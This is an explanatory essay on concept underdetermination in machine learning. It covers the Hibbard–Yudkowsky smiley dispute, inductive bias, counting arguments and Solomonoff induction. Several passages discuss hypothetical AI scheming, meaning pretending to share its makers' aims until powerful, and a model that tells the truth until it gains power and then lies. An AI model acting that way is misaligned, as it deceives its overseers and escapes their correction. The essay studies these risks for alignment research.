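# Whether more computing power or greater intelligence makes a machine learn the concept its teachers meant

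## The dispute over smiling faces, and the terms it needs

In supervised learning, people teach a machine by labelling examples and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. They want it to also answer correctly on cases nobody has labelled, which requires a general rule. But a finite set of examples fits many rules. A hundred photographs of smiling people fit the rule "a person is smiling", but they also fit "the picture contains an upturned mouth", which would be true of a picture of a doll with a painted smile. The teachers had one of these rules in mind, but the machine can't work out which from the labels alone.

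Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued in 2006 that more powerful machines would still have this difficulty. He was disagreeing with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who thought that a machine clever enough to be dangerous could also tell a smile from a drawing of one.

### The proposal and the objection

The dispute goes back to a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines*, in which Hibbard (2001) looked for a way to make machines far cleverer than people safe for people. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes. He proposed to work on the machine's motives instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then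 hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reward a machine's behaviour and unhappiness would penalise it. Hibbard warned that a machine built to maximise average happiness might be rewarded when unhappy people died, and he offered a mother's care for each of her children as a better model.

Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that a machine with these values could satisfy them by drugging people or by making quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy faces. The plan would seem to work as long as the machine lacked the physical means to do either. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that Yudkowsky was describing a reflex, not a mind. A baby starts with simple values about touch, warmth, milk and smiles, and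 as it learns, it connects them to a rich model of its mother. Hibbard valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and his model of the world gave him no reason to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. He thought any truly intelligent machine would elaborate its simple values in the same way.

Three years later, the example changed from mannequins to smiley faces. In *Two draft papers*, an email of 4 June, Yudkowsky (2006) circulated a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the chapter, he quoted the 2001 column and asked whether a superintelligence with such values would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) protested the next day in *Re: Two draft papers*. He wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a system that recognized human expressions more accurately than any living person, and that it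 would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smileys. The messages from the next ten days have the same subject line, so they are easiest to tell apart by date.

### The email of 12 June 2006

Yudkowsky's email of 12 June 2006 contains the most careful version of the argument. It relies on a story about tanks, which Yudkowsky had already used in the draft chapter and would tell again in *Magical Categories* (2008). In the story, researchers wanted a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections) to spot camouflaged tanks. They trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then correctly sorted another hundred photographs that they had held back from training. But the Pentagon tried the network on photographs of its own, and it did no better than chance. The network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones,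 because the researchers' photographs showed every tank under a cloudy sky and every empty forest under a sunny one.

The held-back photographs could not have exposed the mistake, because they came from the same shoot and the clouds appeared with the tanks in those photographs too. A test like this cannot show which of two rules a machine has learned, because both rules give the same answer on every case tested.

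The story is probably a legend. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected printed versions dating back to 1992 and found no primary source. The versions disagree about whose tanks they were, the decade, and the weather. In the 1992 version, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, the tanks were photographed in sunshine. Branwen traces the story's likely origin to the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting at a talk in the early 1960s that a tank-detecting network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. The system Branwen thinks Fredkin heard about probably could not have made this mistake, because its designers processed their images to remove differences in brightness.

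Yudkowsky said in 2008 that the tale might or might not be true, and his argument does not logically depend on it. The argument does require that such a failure be possible, and Branwen also lists better-documented cases. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich described his own project to recognise 54 classes of insect. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol one box, and therefore one class, at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. The legend is not evidence of how often this happens, and Branwen thinks it happens much less often than the story's popularity suggests.

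Yudkowsky then wrote that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way if it had the same examples. If the researchers had wanted a weather detector instead, they might have used the same photographs and labels with a slightly different learning algorithm, and found to their dismay that the network had learned to detect tanks. They would naturally have called it stupid for missing the difference between sun and cloud, though the photographs were the same and only their aim had changed. In his first reply, of 6 June, Yudkowsky had already said that people measure a machine's stupidity by how far its answers fall from their own aims, which he called a trap he had spent some years in himself.

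Yudkowsky's example of the planet-sized network supports slightly less than he claimed. It shows that nothing in the photographs forces a larger network to learn to recognize tanks, but not that a larger network would still learn to recognize the weather. He allows, in his own reversed version of the example, that a slightly different algorithm would learn differently. Size might also change what the network learns, for better or worse, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

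The email mainly distinguishes telling two things apart from sorting them as somebody wishes. Telling them apart is trivial. A photograph of a hidden tank and a photograph of an empty forest are different strings of ones and zeros, so a program only has to check whether the strings are equal. Sorting pictures into "plus" and "minus" as somebody wishes takes information that isn't in the pictures, because no picture is labelled with its pile and the number of ways to divide up all possible pictures is astronomically large. So Yudkowsky could agree with Hibbard that a superintelligence would see the difference between a molecular smiley and a smiling human being, but he denied that it would therefore put them in different piles.

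He made the point concrete with two imaginary sets of data. Dataset 1 is the training set. It has three smiles marked plus, and twelve other things (six dogs, three cats, two boats and a car) marked minus. The machine then grows into a superintelligence and meets Dataset 2, eighteen unlabelled items of which some belong to kinds it has never seen. Two of the ways to sort them are these:

| Kind of item | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Sorting the teachers want | Another sorting that fits Dataset 1 |
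|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | 3, marked plus | 2 | plus | plus |
| Dogs, cats, boats, cars | 12, marked minus | 8 | minus | minus |
| Galaxies, nanofactories | none | 5 | minus | minus |
| Molecular smileys | none | 3 | minus | plus |

Both sortings agree with every label the machine received, but they classify three items differently. Inspecting Dataset 2 more closely will not settle those three, because the missing information is a fact about the teachers. Yudkowsky concluded that the machine must already have this information before it receives Dataset 2. The teachers supplied Dataset 1 for that purpose, but the machine may have been sorting it by a method unlike theirs. "You cannot throw computing power at this problem," Yudkowsky wrote, adding that brute intelligence was not the issue either.

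### Names for the parts

The *intended concept* is the sorting rule that the people who chose or labelled the examples had in mind, here something like "a human being smiling". A *rival concept* is a different rule that gives the same label to every training example but differs on some other cases, such as "anything with the shape of a smile". *Underdetermination* means that the examples fit more than one concept, so the examples alone cannot show which one was intended.

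A learner in that state still gives answers, so something other than the examples must determine them. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one concept over another when both fit the examples. It can come from the network's design. Branwen notes that convolutional networks, a common design for images, favour edges and small geometric patterns over average brightness, which would make them more likely to learn the concept of a tank. In a learner that uses explicit probabilities, the bias is each concept's *prior weight*, the probability the learner assigns it before seeing any examples.

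Teachers can also add a *disambiguating example*, a labelled case on which the intended concept and a rival disagree. One photograph of a tank in sunshine would have been enough in the army's case, at least against a network that had to fit every label. Yudkowsky's second version of Dataset 1, in the 2008 essay, shows both the use and the limit of such examples. In the 2006 version all the faces are smiling, so "any human face" fits the labels as well as "smile" does. The 2008 version includes four frowns marked minus, which rule out "any human face" but not the molecular smiley. To rule that out, the teachers would have to think of a molecular smiley beforehand and mark it minus, and then perhaps do the same for the realistic miniature sculpture of a face that Yudkowsky mentions next.

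This would matter less if machines only encountered cases like those in training. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the kinds of cases in training and in use, such as new weather for the tank detector, or nanofactories and molecular smileys for the superintelligence.

### Hibbard's side

Hibbard thought Yudkowsky had picked easy targets. In his message of 7 June he asked whether Yudkowsky was claiming that reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour, must fail to produce intelligence, or that it can produce intelligence but must then fail at friendliness (Yudkowsky's word for a machine acting well towards people). Hibbard wrote that the army's network was a primitive device that failed at intelligence, and that a system unable to tell a human from a smiley failed "for trivial reasons". He had never proposed using networks like the army's. He insisted throughout that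 reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, which many algorithms might solve, and the right ones were still unknown.

Hibbard sharpened the complaint in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), a public page for readers of the chapter. He pointed out that engineers can train even simple networks to distinguish smiley faces from human ones, and said the chapter contradicts itself by assuming a machine intelligent enough to run the galaxy but too unintelligent to make that distinction. This charge is mistaken, because Yudkowsky's machine can tell the two apart but still puts them in the same category. The point about training also proves less than Hibbard wanted, because engineers who train a network on the difference give it disambiguating examples, which they can do only for differences they have thought of.

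Hibbard's last message, of 15 June, makes a better argument. People disagree at the margins, but they agree very widely about how to classify things, and that consensus is how they understand one another. An intelligent machine will learn to classify as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". On this view, the machine's task is to predict human judgements. It has much more evidence about those than fifteen labelled items, and a more intelligent machine will predict them better. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was among those who took a similar view of capable learners. But the argument assumes that the machine values agreeing with humans. Engineers have to give it that value, and if they do so by example, the examples will also fit concepts other than the "agreement" and "human" they meant.

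Hibbard had by then given up the 2001 design. In a 2004 paper he proposed two learning processes that run continuously, side by side. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The second learns how to behave, and is rewarded for happiness as the first has learned to recognise it. Hibbard thought recognition that people could keep correcting was safer than fixed recognition, because the world would change, especially under the influence of intelligent machines. He told Yudkowsky that he repudiated the hard-wiring and asked him to criticise the newer version.

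Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He suggested that instead of molecular smileys, the machine would make molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" and count these as human agreement. He had a fair point that "agreement" can be misread too, but the change deserves more credit than he gave it, because continued learning can supply disambiguating examples that a fixed design lacks. Somebody can say no the first time the machine proposes a molecular smiley. Yudkowsky's message of 6 June contains a stronger reply. While the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody labels one. Once it can make them, it can make so many that they would outweigh any number of human frowns. The two-process design therefore depends on whether the machine asks about doubtful cases before acting or learns only from the results, and the exchange leaves that open.

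Hibbard also offered a stronger scenario for Yudkowsky to attack, with six conditions. These included that the machine would weight unhappiness more heavily than happiness, count the dead as maximally unhappy so that it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people, and model what makes each person happy over the long term. His first condition was that the machine recognise humans and their emotions as accurately as any human. Yudkowsky answered that "recognise accurately" makes the classification sound like a feature of the data, and that "classify in the same way humans do" would be better. Hibbard accepted the change, but the reworded condition assumes most of what they were disputing.

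### Three questions

The dispute was heated partly because the two men were answering different questions. One question is whether the machine can represent the intended concept. A model represents a concept if it can sort cases by that concept. Telling pictures apart is not enough, since a program that checks whether two files are identical can tell any two pictures apart without having a concept of a smile. Hibbard's confidence that future recognition would surpass any person's is a claim about representation, and it was a reasonable prediction for ordinary smiles. Yudkowsky was less sure about unusual cases, where he thought the boundary of a word like "smile" depends on what people value.

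Even if a machine can represent the intended concept, the examples may not make it prefer that concept. A model prefers a concept if it uses that concept when the examples leave the choice open. A network might be able to compute both "tank" and "cloudy" and still base its answer on the clouds. The tank story and the two datasets are both about preference, so evidence that a machine can represent the intended concept does not settle whether the machine prefers it.

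The remaining question is whether the machine acts on the concept. Robin Lee Powell, a bystander to the dispute, raised it with Hibbard in an exchange on 8 June 2006. Powell worried that a machine devoted to human happiness would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that the machine would recognise happiness as accurately as Powell did and have as good a model of what makes people happy, and asked why it would then do something Powell could see they would not want. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the machine cared only about making them happy. He was willing to grant the machine all the understanding Hibbard claimed for it, but denied that this understanding would govern what it did. Hibbard responded that what people say is part of how they express their emotions, so the machine would take account of it.

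An example from Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* seems to belong here too. Suppose a machine learns exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. Once it is powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles and starts making copies. This machine represents the concept "smile", prefers it and acts on it. But its makers wanted people to be happy, and had chosen smiles only as a sign of happiness to train on. Anyone answering one of the three questions therefore has to specify which concept they mean, since a machine can pass on "smile" and fail on "what its makers would welcome".

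### Four senses of capability

"Computing power" and "intelligence" are loose terms, and their meanings shift during the dispute among at least four possibilities. The simplest is more computation on the same data, through longer training or a wider search among the rules that fit. The second is a larger model, such as the planet-sized network. The third is more background knowledge, meaning information from outside the labelled examples. The fourth is better reasoning, which lets a machine draw more conclusions from the information it has, including conclusions about what its teachers intended.

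Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against more computation on the same data. If Dataset 1 fits both sortings, processing it for longer will not make it fit only one. His planet-sized network extends the point to larger models, though he allows that size may alter inductive bias. In both cases he holds the examples fixed. Hibbard's superintelligence, however, also has models of individual people and of how they affect one another, talks with them constantly, and can reason about all of this. A thought experiment with fixed examples does not directly address these gains in background knowledge and reasoning.

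In the email of 12 June, Yudkowsky required additional information in the machine's prior state, but his argument doesn't require that information to come from labels. Engineers now supply a great deal of it through *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text or images in bulk. The pretrained model can then undergo *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. A pretrained model that received Dataset 1 would already have absorbed much of what people have written about smiles, about dolls and drawings, and about the difference. Neither man discussed such a learner in 2006. It might use that knowledge to sort the molecular smileys as its teachers would wish, or it might have the knowledge and still sort by shape.

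## Why examples alone do not single out a concept

Yudkowsky's two datasets show that at least one rival concept can fit the labels as well as the intended one. To count the rivals, suppose that n yes-or-no attributes describe each object. Each attribute doubles the number of possible objects, so there are 2^n of them. A concept labels each object plus or minus, so each object doubles the number of possible concepts, giving 2^(2^n).

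### The count

Suppose objects are described by three attributes: whether they have an upturned mouth, whether they are alive, and whether they are larger than a hand. This gives 8 kinds of object and 256 possible concepts, since a concept can include or exclude each kind. The teachers label five of the kinds, with a smiling person as a positive example and a horse, a beetle, a boat and a pebble as negative ones. Each label rules out half of the remaining concepts, so five labels leave 8. These 8 concepts all fit the labels but differ on whether to include a frog with an upturned mouth, a smiling statue, and a molecular smiley.

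| Rule that fits all five labels | Frog | Statue | Molecular smiley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upturned mouth | plus | plus | plus |
| Upturned mouth and alive | plus | minus | minus |
| Upturned mouth and large | minus | plus | minus |
| Upturned mouth and alive and large | minus | minus | minus |
| Upturned mouth, and alive or large (or both) | plus | plus | minus |
| Upturned mouth, and alive or small (or both) | plus | minus | plus |
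| Upturned mouth, and large or lifeless (or both) | minus | plus | plus |
| Upturned mouth, and either both alive and large or neither | minus | minus | plus |

The teachers had smiling people in mind, so they would want the rule "upturned mouth and alive and large", but the labels fit the other seven rules equally well. Every column has four pluses and four minuses, because each rule has a twin that differs from it only on that column's object. A learner that gave all eight rules equal prior weight would assign a probability of one half to a molecular smiley being a plus, the same as before the teachers labelled anything. A label for the frog would cut the eight rules to four, but those would still split evenly on the smiley. More computation doesn't help, because the whole table is already written out.

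Every added attribute squares the number of concepts, so four attributes give 65,536 and five give more than four billion. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky used the example of a 256-by-256 black-and-white image. It has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits, and 2^(2^65536) ways to sort them into two piles. He concluded that supervised learning is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias. Without an inductive bias, a learner would need labels for all 2^65536 images. A million labels would still leave 2^(2^65536 − 1,000,000) ways to sort the images.

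### What a learner has to add

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the general point in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). A learner with no bias would keep every concept that fits the examples and answer only when all of those concepts agree. In the example above, it could answer only for the five kinds of object it has labels for, as a lookup table would. Mitchell argued that a learner needs a bias, and asked where a good one might come from. His suggestions included factual knowledge of the subject, knowledge of where the examples came from, and a preference for simple rules. The first two are background knowledge, so a more capable learner might have a better bias, but the improvement would not come from the labels.

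Restricting the rules a learner considers is one kind of bias. Suppose it considers only rules that join attributes with "and". Four of the eight rules remain, the ones in the top half of the table, and three of them label the molecular smiley minus. A learner that took a majority vote among them would now get the smiley right, though the votes on the frog and the statue would still be tied.

Learning theory shows how much such a restriction can reduce the number of examples needed. If a learner considers only N concepts, one of which is correct, then (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)) random examples are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the N concepts that fits them all will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. An "and" rule over a 256 by 256 image requires each pixel to be black, requires it to be white, or ignores it, so N is 3^65536. About 1.44 million examples are enough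 for 95% accuracy with 99% confidence. If the learner considers every possible concept, the formula gives a number larger than the number of possible images.

The guarantee requires the correct concept to be among the N, but hardly any "and" rule over pixels describes a smile. It also requires new cases to come from the same source as the examples. Molecular smileys don't, so even a learner that met the guarantee could misclassify all of them.

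A preference for simple rules may not be enough to supply the missing bias, because what counts as simple depends on the language one starts with. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this difficulty in 1955 and called it the new riddle of induction. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives a version in which a thing is "grue" if it is green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue before that date and green afterwards. Every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems the simpler hypothesis, because the definition of "grue" needs a date. But to somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", it is "green" that needs the date, since a green thing is grue until 2030 and bleen after it. Aaronson thinks the theory of computation helps clarify the riddle but does not solve it.

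Goodman's trick also works on the table of smiles, without any dates. Suppose a thing is "matched" if it is both alive and large, or neither. A learner with the attributes "upturned mouth", "matched" and "large" can still describe all eight kinds of object. "Upturned mouth and matched" is now a short rule, and it covers both the molecular smiley and the smiling person. "Alive" now takes a longer rule, "matched and large, or neither". Four "and" rules again fit the five labels, but two of them now give the smiley a plus, where only one did before. The vote on the smiley is therefore tied, although the examples and the preference for "and" rules are the same.

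Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in none. That may explain why people choose "green", but a machine trained only on labelled emeralds has no access to this history of human speech.

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 shows that no bias is better than the others if every possible target function, meaning every rule that might have produced the labels, counts equally. Averaged over all these functions, the error on cases outside the training set is the same for every learning algorithm.

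In the three-attribute example, the eight rules in the table are the possible targets. A learner that marks the frog, the statue and the smiley all minus gets three right under one target, two under three targets, one under another three, and none under the last. Its average over the eight targets is one and a half out of three. Any other set of answers has the same average, so neither a cleverer method nor a bigger computer can improve it.

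The theorem depends on counting all target functions equally, and we have no reason to do that for real teachers. Almost all of the 2^(2^65536) ways to sort images follow no pattern. Describing one would take a list of images longer than any person could read, so no teacher has ever had one in mind. When some targets are more likely than others, a learner whose bias favours the likely ones will do better than average. The theorem therefore shows that a learner's success on new cases has to come from a match between its bias and the concepts people teach, but it is no evidence that machines fail to learn what people mean.

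### Testing a finished model

The number of possible functions also limits what people can establish about a machine after training. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, has argued this for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), his opinion article for Scientific American, summarises a proof he had published in the journal *AI & Society*. He argues that because people can put a language model into endlessly many situations, the number of functions it might have learned is for practical purposes infinite. Testers see it in only a few of these situations, and never in the one that worries them most, where it has real power over people.

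Arvan compared the function "tell humans the truth" with a function that tells the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and lies from then on. Every observation before that date fits both. He concluded that neither safety tests nor research on a model's inner workings can show which one it has learned, because both cover only a tiny share of the possible situations. Giving the model good goals wouldn't help, since nobody could know how it had interpreted them. Arvan thinks people can only get adequate behaviour from such models the way they get it from one another, through police, military and social incentives.

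The second function has the same structure as "grue", with lying in place of blue. Its date has now passed, but a sceptic can choose a later one. Arvan is right that no finite set of tests can prove that a model will always tell the truth. But the same reasoning applies to every prediction from experience, including the prediction that his remedy, police and incentives, will work on machines next year. If it rules out reliable knowledge of language models, it also rules out knowing that this remedy will work. Two functions can fit the evidence equally well without being equally probable, and Arvan needs a reason to think that training makes the second likely enough to worry about.

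His argument is also weaker against research on a model's inner workings than against tests of its behaviour. Many functions fit the answers a model has given, but the numbers inside the finished network determine what it will compute for any input. Researchers can't yet work out the function from those numbers when a network has billions of them. This is a serious practical limit, but it doesn't follow from the number of functions that fit the answers.

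### Whether counting proves too much

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) object that if a large number of rivals were enough to make a wrong concept likely, neural networks would hardly ever work. They were responding to an argument described by Joe Carlsmith, who had written a long report on scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its makers' aims until it is strong enough to pursue its own. According to that argument, many more goals would lead a system to scheme than to behave honestly, so training is likelier to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope answered with a parody in which training should nearly always produce a network that fails on new data, because many more functions fit only the training data than fit new data as well.

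They illustrated the parody with an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every pair. The network trained on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the possible assignments fit those problems, and the share of these that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to calculate. Yet networks trained on this task generalise to problems they haven't seen.

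Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Belrose and Pope cited, showed that networks can represent the bad functions. They rewarded networks for doing badly on data outside the training set, and obtained networks that were almost perfect on the training examples but did about as well as chance on new ones. In one such experiment, the bad networks scored below 53%, where chance was 50%, while ordinary training reached 98.5%. Most of the bad networks had internal numbers similar to those of the good ones, but ordinary training still did not find them.

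*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* similarly compares a polynomial with a neural network. A polynomial of degree 500,000, fitted to 50,000 points, has about 450,000 degrees of freedom left over and should be useless for predicting values between the points. But a neural network with 500,000 adjustable numbers, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, classifies new digits well.

These results show that even if most functions that fit are wrong, it does not follow that training will probably find a wrong one. The count is still correct, since all those functions do fit the 992 addition problems, so something other than the problems must have led the network to addition. The experiments are good evidence that networks have a strong inductive bias, and that it is a good one for some tasks.

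They are weaker evidence that the bias favours intended concepts over rivals. The parody is about networks that fail on new data of the same kind, but the network in the tank story learned "cloudy", a simple rule that generalised well within the researchers' photographs. A bias against wild functions would not have excluded that rule.

Belrose and Pope cite a finding by John Miller and colleagues that performance in training predicts performance on test sets that look fairly different. But training performance can be a reliable predictor even when accuracy falls on the new test set, and these test sets differ from the training data far less than a galaxy of molecular smileys would. Belrose and Pope also wrote that deep learning must generalise as people want, since otherwise it would not be economically useful. Some of that usefulness comes from engineers who notice a failure and add examples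 until it goes away.

Critics replying under the essay mostly said that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and others wanted to count networks or programs instead of functions. Many settings of a network's internal numbers compute the same function, and simple functions have more of these settings than complicated ones. Similarly, a short program in a large file leaves most of the file free for junk that doesn't affect the program's output, and each version of the junk counts as another program for the same function. If we count this way, we should expect networks to learn simple patterns and generalise, as they do. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, concluded that counting and a preference for simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing.

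Byrnes still thought that the corrected count supports worry about goals. He argued that "the goal is", followed by whatever junk comes next, is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness" and yields a goal nobody chose. He also argued that training excludes most sorting rules, because a rule has to reproduce the teachers' labels to survive, but would exclude hardly any goals in a system that understands its situation and plans ahead. Such a system could give the right answers in training for the sake of almost any goal. If he is right, better reasoning increases the number of goals that fit. Byrnes accepted that the count is negligible evidence if systems with that kind of understanding are ruled out for other reasons.

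One commenter on the essay asked what counting the possible rules adds once simplicity decides their weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about the chance of heads is wrong, but one can still be confident that it is near 0.6. The commenter had in mind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's website says a machine might pursue something it was not trained for "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." The commenter countered with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a program learned to play a video game. The coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand edge, and the program learned to go right. When the experimenters moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds, the program went for the coin. Astronomically many strange rules also fit the new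 rounds, but the program learned none of them. A few disambiguating examples were enough because the network's bias had left only one or two rules as serious candidates.

The same issue came up in 2025 in the discussion that followed the book's announcement. Critics said that the argument that many rules fit the examples equally well leaves out networks' bias towards simple functions. Defenders replied that several simple functions may still fit, and that nobody knows how to choose examples that rule out all but the intended one. Both points can be right, because a bias towards simple rules makes the outcome of training easier to predict but does not ensure that the network learns the intended concept. It could predictably learn to recognise cloudy skies instead of tanks. The critics did not claim otherwise, and the commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay said that the simplest generalisation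 need not be the one people want.

Counting also requires deciding what to count, and *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) shows how much depends on that decision with a puzzle about a circle that has an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. If somebody draws a chord, a straight line between two points of the circle, "at random", how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? The question has no answer until somebody says how the chord is chosen. Picking its two endpoints at random gives one third, picking a random point on a radius and drawing the chord through it at a right angle gives one half, and picking the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives one quarter. The rules for smiles have the same problem. The chance that a molecular smiley counts as a plus is one half if all eight rules weigh equally, and one quarter if only the "and" rules in the original vocabulary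 do.

A commenter on that post objected that friendly goals will make up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any way of counting, unless someone builds very specific information into it. The post's author replied that of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but evolution regularly produces legs. The example shows that a process can reach a rare outcome if it selects for it, but not that training selects for what people want. The author accepted that counting provides some evidence, which is more than Belrose and Pope allow, but thought it should carry less weight the less the counted objects resemble the options training actually selects from.

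Mitchell's conclusion still holds. Every learner that labels new cases needs an inductive bias, and Belrose and Pope's own evidence depends on networks having a strong one. Whether that bias favours the intended concept depends on the learner's design and on what it learned before it saw the labels. The number of possible concepts is the same for a small network, a large one, and one that has read everything people have written about smiles, so it doesn't help predict which of these networks would label the molecular smiley minus.

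## What a learner with unlimited computation still cannot settle

Yudkowsky's planet-sized network was finite, so one could reply that a machine with more computing power would work out what its teachers meant. We can test that reply by considering a learner with unlimited computing power, which can check the labels against every concept that any computer could compute. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described such a learner around 1960.

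### A learner that tests every concept

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol of a sequence, but it adapts easily to labelled examples. The learner starts with every concept for which some computer program can take a description of an object and answer plus or minus. It gives each concept a prior weight of 2^(−k), where k is the length in bits of the shortest program for that concept, so each extra bit halves the weight. When a label arrives, the learner removes every concept that contradicts it. To classify a new object, it takes a weighted vote among the remaining concepts.

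The weight 2^(−k) is also the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin k times, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. If no program is the beginning of another, the same tosses can never produce two of them, so the weights add up to at most 1. Solomonoff's own formula, as *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives it, counts every program with the right output, not only the shortest. This is close to Hubinger's suggestion that people should count programs instead of functions.

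No real machine can carry out Solomonoff induction. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) calls it arguably the "gold standard" for predicting sequences without any knowledge of the subject, but adds that it is uncomputable. The learner would have to identify which programs run forever without answering, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. No computer, however fast, could match Solomonoff's learner, so if that learner cannot settle a question, more computation on the same data won't settle it either.

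### The mistake bound

If the teachers reveal the correct label after each guess, the learner makes at most k mistakes when the intended concept is k bits long. The concepts' weights add up to at most 1 at the start. Whenever the learner guesses wrong, the concepts that won the vote had at least half of the remaining weight, and the label rules them all out. After m mistakes, the remaining weight is therefore at most 2^(−m). The intended concept agrees with every label, so its weight of 2^(−k) is still included. This means 2^(−k) is at most 2^(−m), so m is at most k.

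If a 10,000-bit program (about 1,250 characters of text) can recognise a smile, the learner will make at most 10,000 mistakes, however many images it sees. This limit holds even if someone picks the images to be as confusing as possible, whereas the guarantee for "and" rules required new cases to come from the same source as the old ones.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, prove a similar bound for a learner that gives probabilities instead of firm answers. If the learner gives the correct label probability p, a fraction p of the current weight remains after the label arrives. The product of these fractions is at least 2^(−k), because the intended concept is never eliminated. The error on each case is 1 − p, which is at most ln(1/p), so the errors add up to at most k ln 2, or about 0.69k. Their bound has an additional constant.

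Bauwens and Kuznetsov also prove that a learner can lose this guarantee if it treats objects and labels as one long sequence and tries to predict all of it. Its total error on the labels can then grow without limit, although very slowly, even when the correct label is always the same. In training a classifier to tell black-and-white films from colour ones, for example, the rule is short, but a program that predicted the films themselves would be enormous.

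A more serious limit is that the bound counts only mistakes that a label corrects. Yudkowsky's machine receives no labels for Dataset 2, so nothing rules out a wrong concept that fits Dataset 1. The machine could classify Dataset 1 without a mistake, then misclassify all three molecular smileys and every other one it meets, without violating the bound.

### A difference of ten bits

Suppose two concepts fit every label so far. The shortest program for the rival concept, "anything with the shape of a smile", is 500 bits long, and the shortest for the intended concept, "a human being smiling", is 510. These lengths are invented, but the intended concept could easily need the longer program, because that program has to describe a human being as well as a smile. The prior weights are 2^(−500) and 2^(−510), so the learner favours the rival by 2^10, or 1,024, to 1. If no other concepts remain,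 it gives a molecular smiley a probability of 1,024/1,025, about 99.9%, of being a plus.

A faster machine would reach the same ratio of 1,024 to 1 in the rival concept's favour sooner. A million photographs of smiling people would not change that ratio, because both concepts label every one of them plus and so neither loses weight. One molecular smiley labelled minus would rule out the rival after a single mistake by the learner. If the intended concept had instead been ten bits shorter than the rival, the learner would have favoured it without that label, at any speed.

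The learner might still act sensibly on the wrong probability if it knew how much harm a mistake would do. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a test that puts a patient's chance of cancer at 10%. If missing a cancer is a loss of 1 and treating a healthy patient is a loss of 0.01, the expected loss is 0.009 with treatment and 0.1 without it, so the doctor should treat the patient even though the patient probably doesn't have cancer. Similarly, the learner should make no molecular smileys if a wrong one does more than 1,024 times as much harm as a right one does good. But the teachers would then have to convey the size of the harm, which may be no easier than conveying the concept.

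The preference for short programs counts against some rivals. Marcus Arvan's hypothetical function, which gives true answers until a certain midnight and false ones afterwards, has to specify a date. Picking one day out of the next 8,192, a little over 22 years, takes 13 bits, so a typical function of this kind has about 1/8,192 of the weight of plain truth-telling, and less once the bits for the switch to lying are added. That gives a tester a reason to expect the truth tomorrow, but not a proof. "Grue" is penalised in the same way because it also has to specify a date. A rival that is itself short, such as "say whatever the labeller will believe", avoids this penalty.

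### The choice of language

All these lengths depend on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much they can change from one language to another. For any two languages, one can write an interpreter in the first that runs programs written in the second. If the interpreter is c bits long, a concept that takes k bits in the second language takes at most k + c bits in the first, because one can put the interpreter in front of the program. The constant c depends on the two languages but is the same for every concept.

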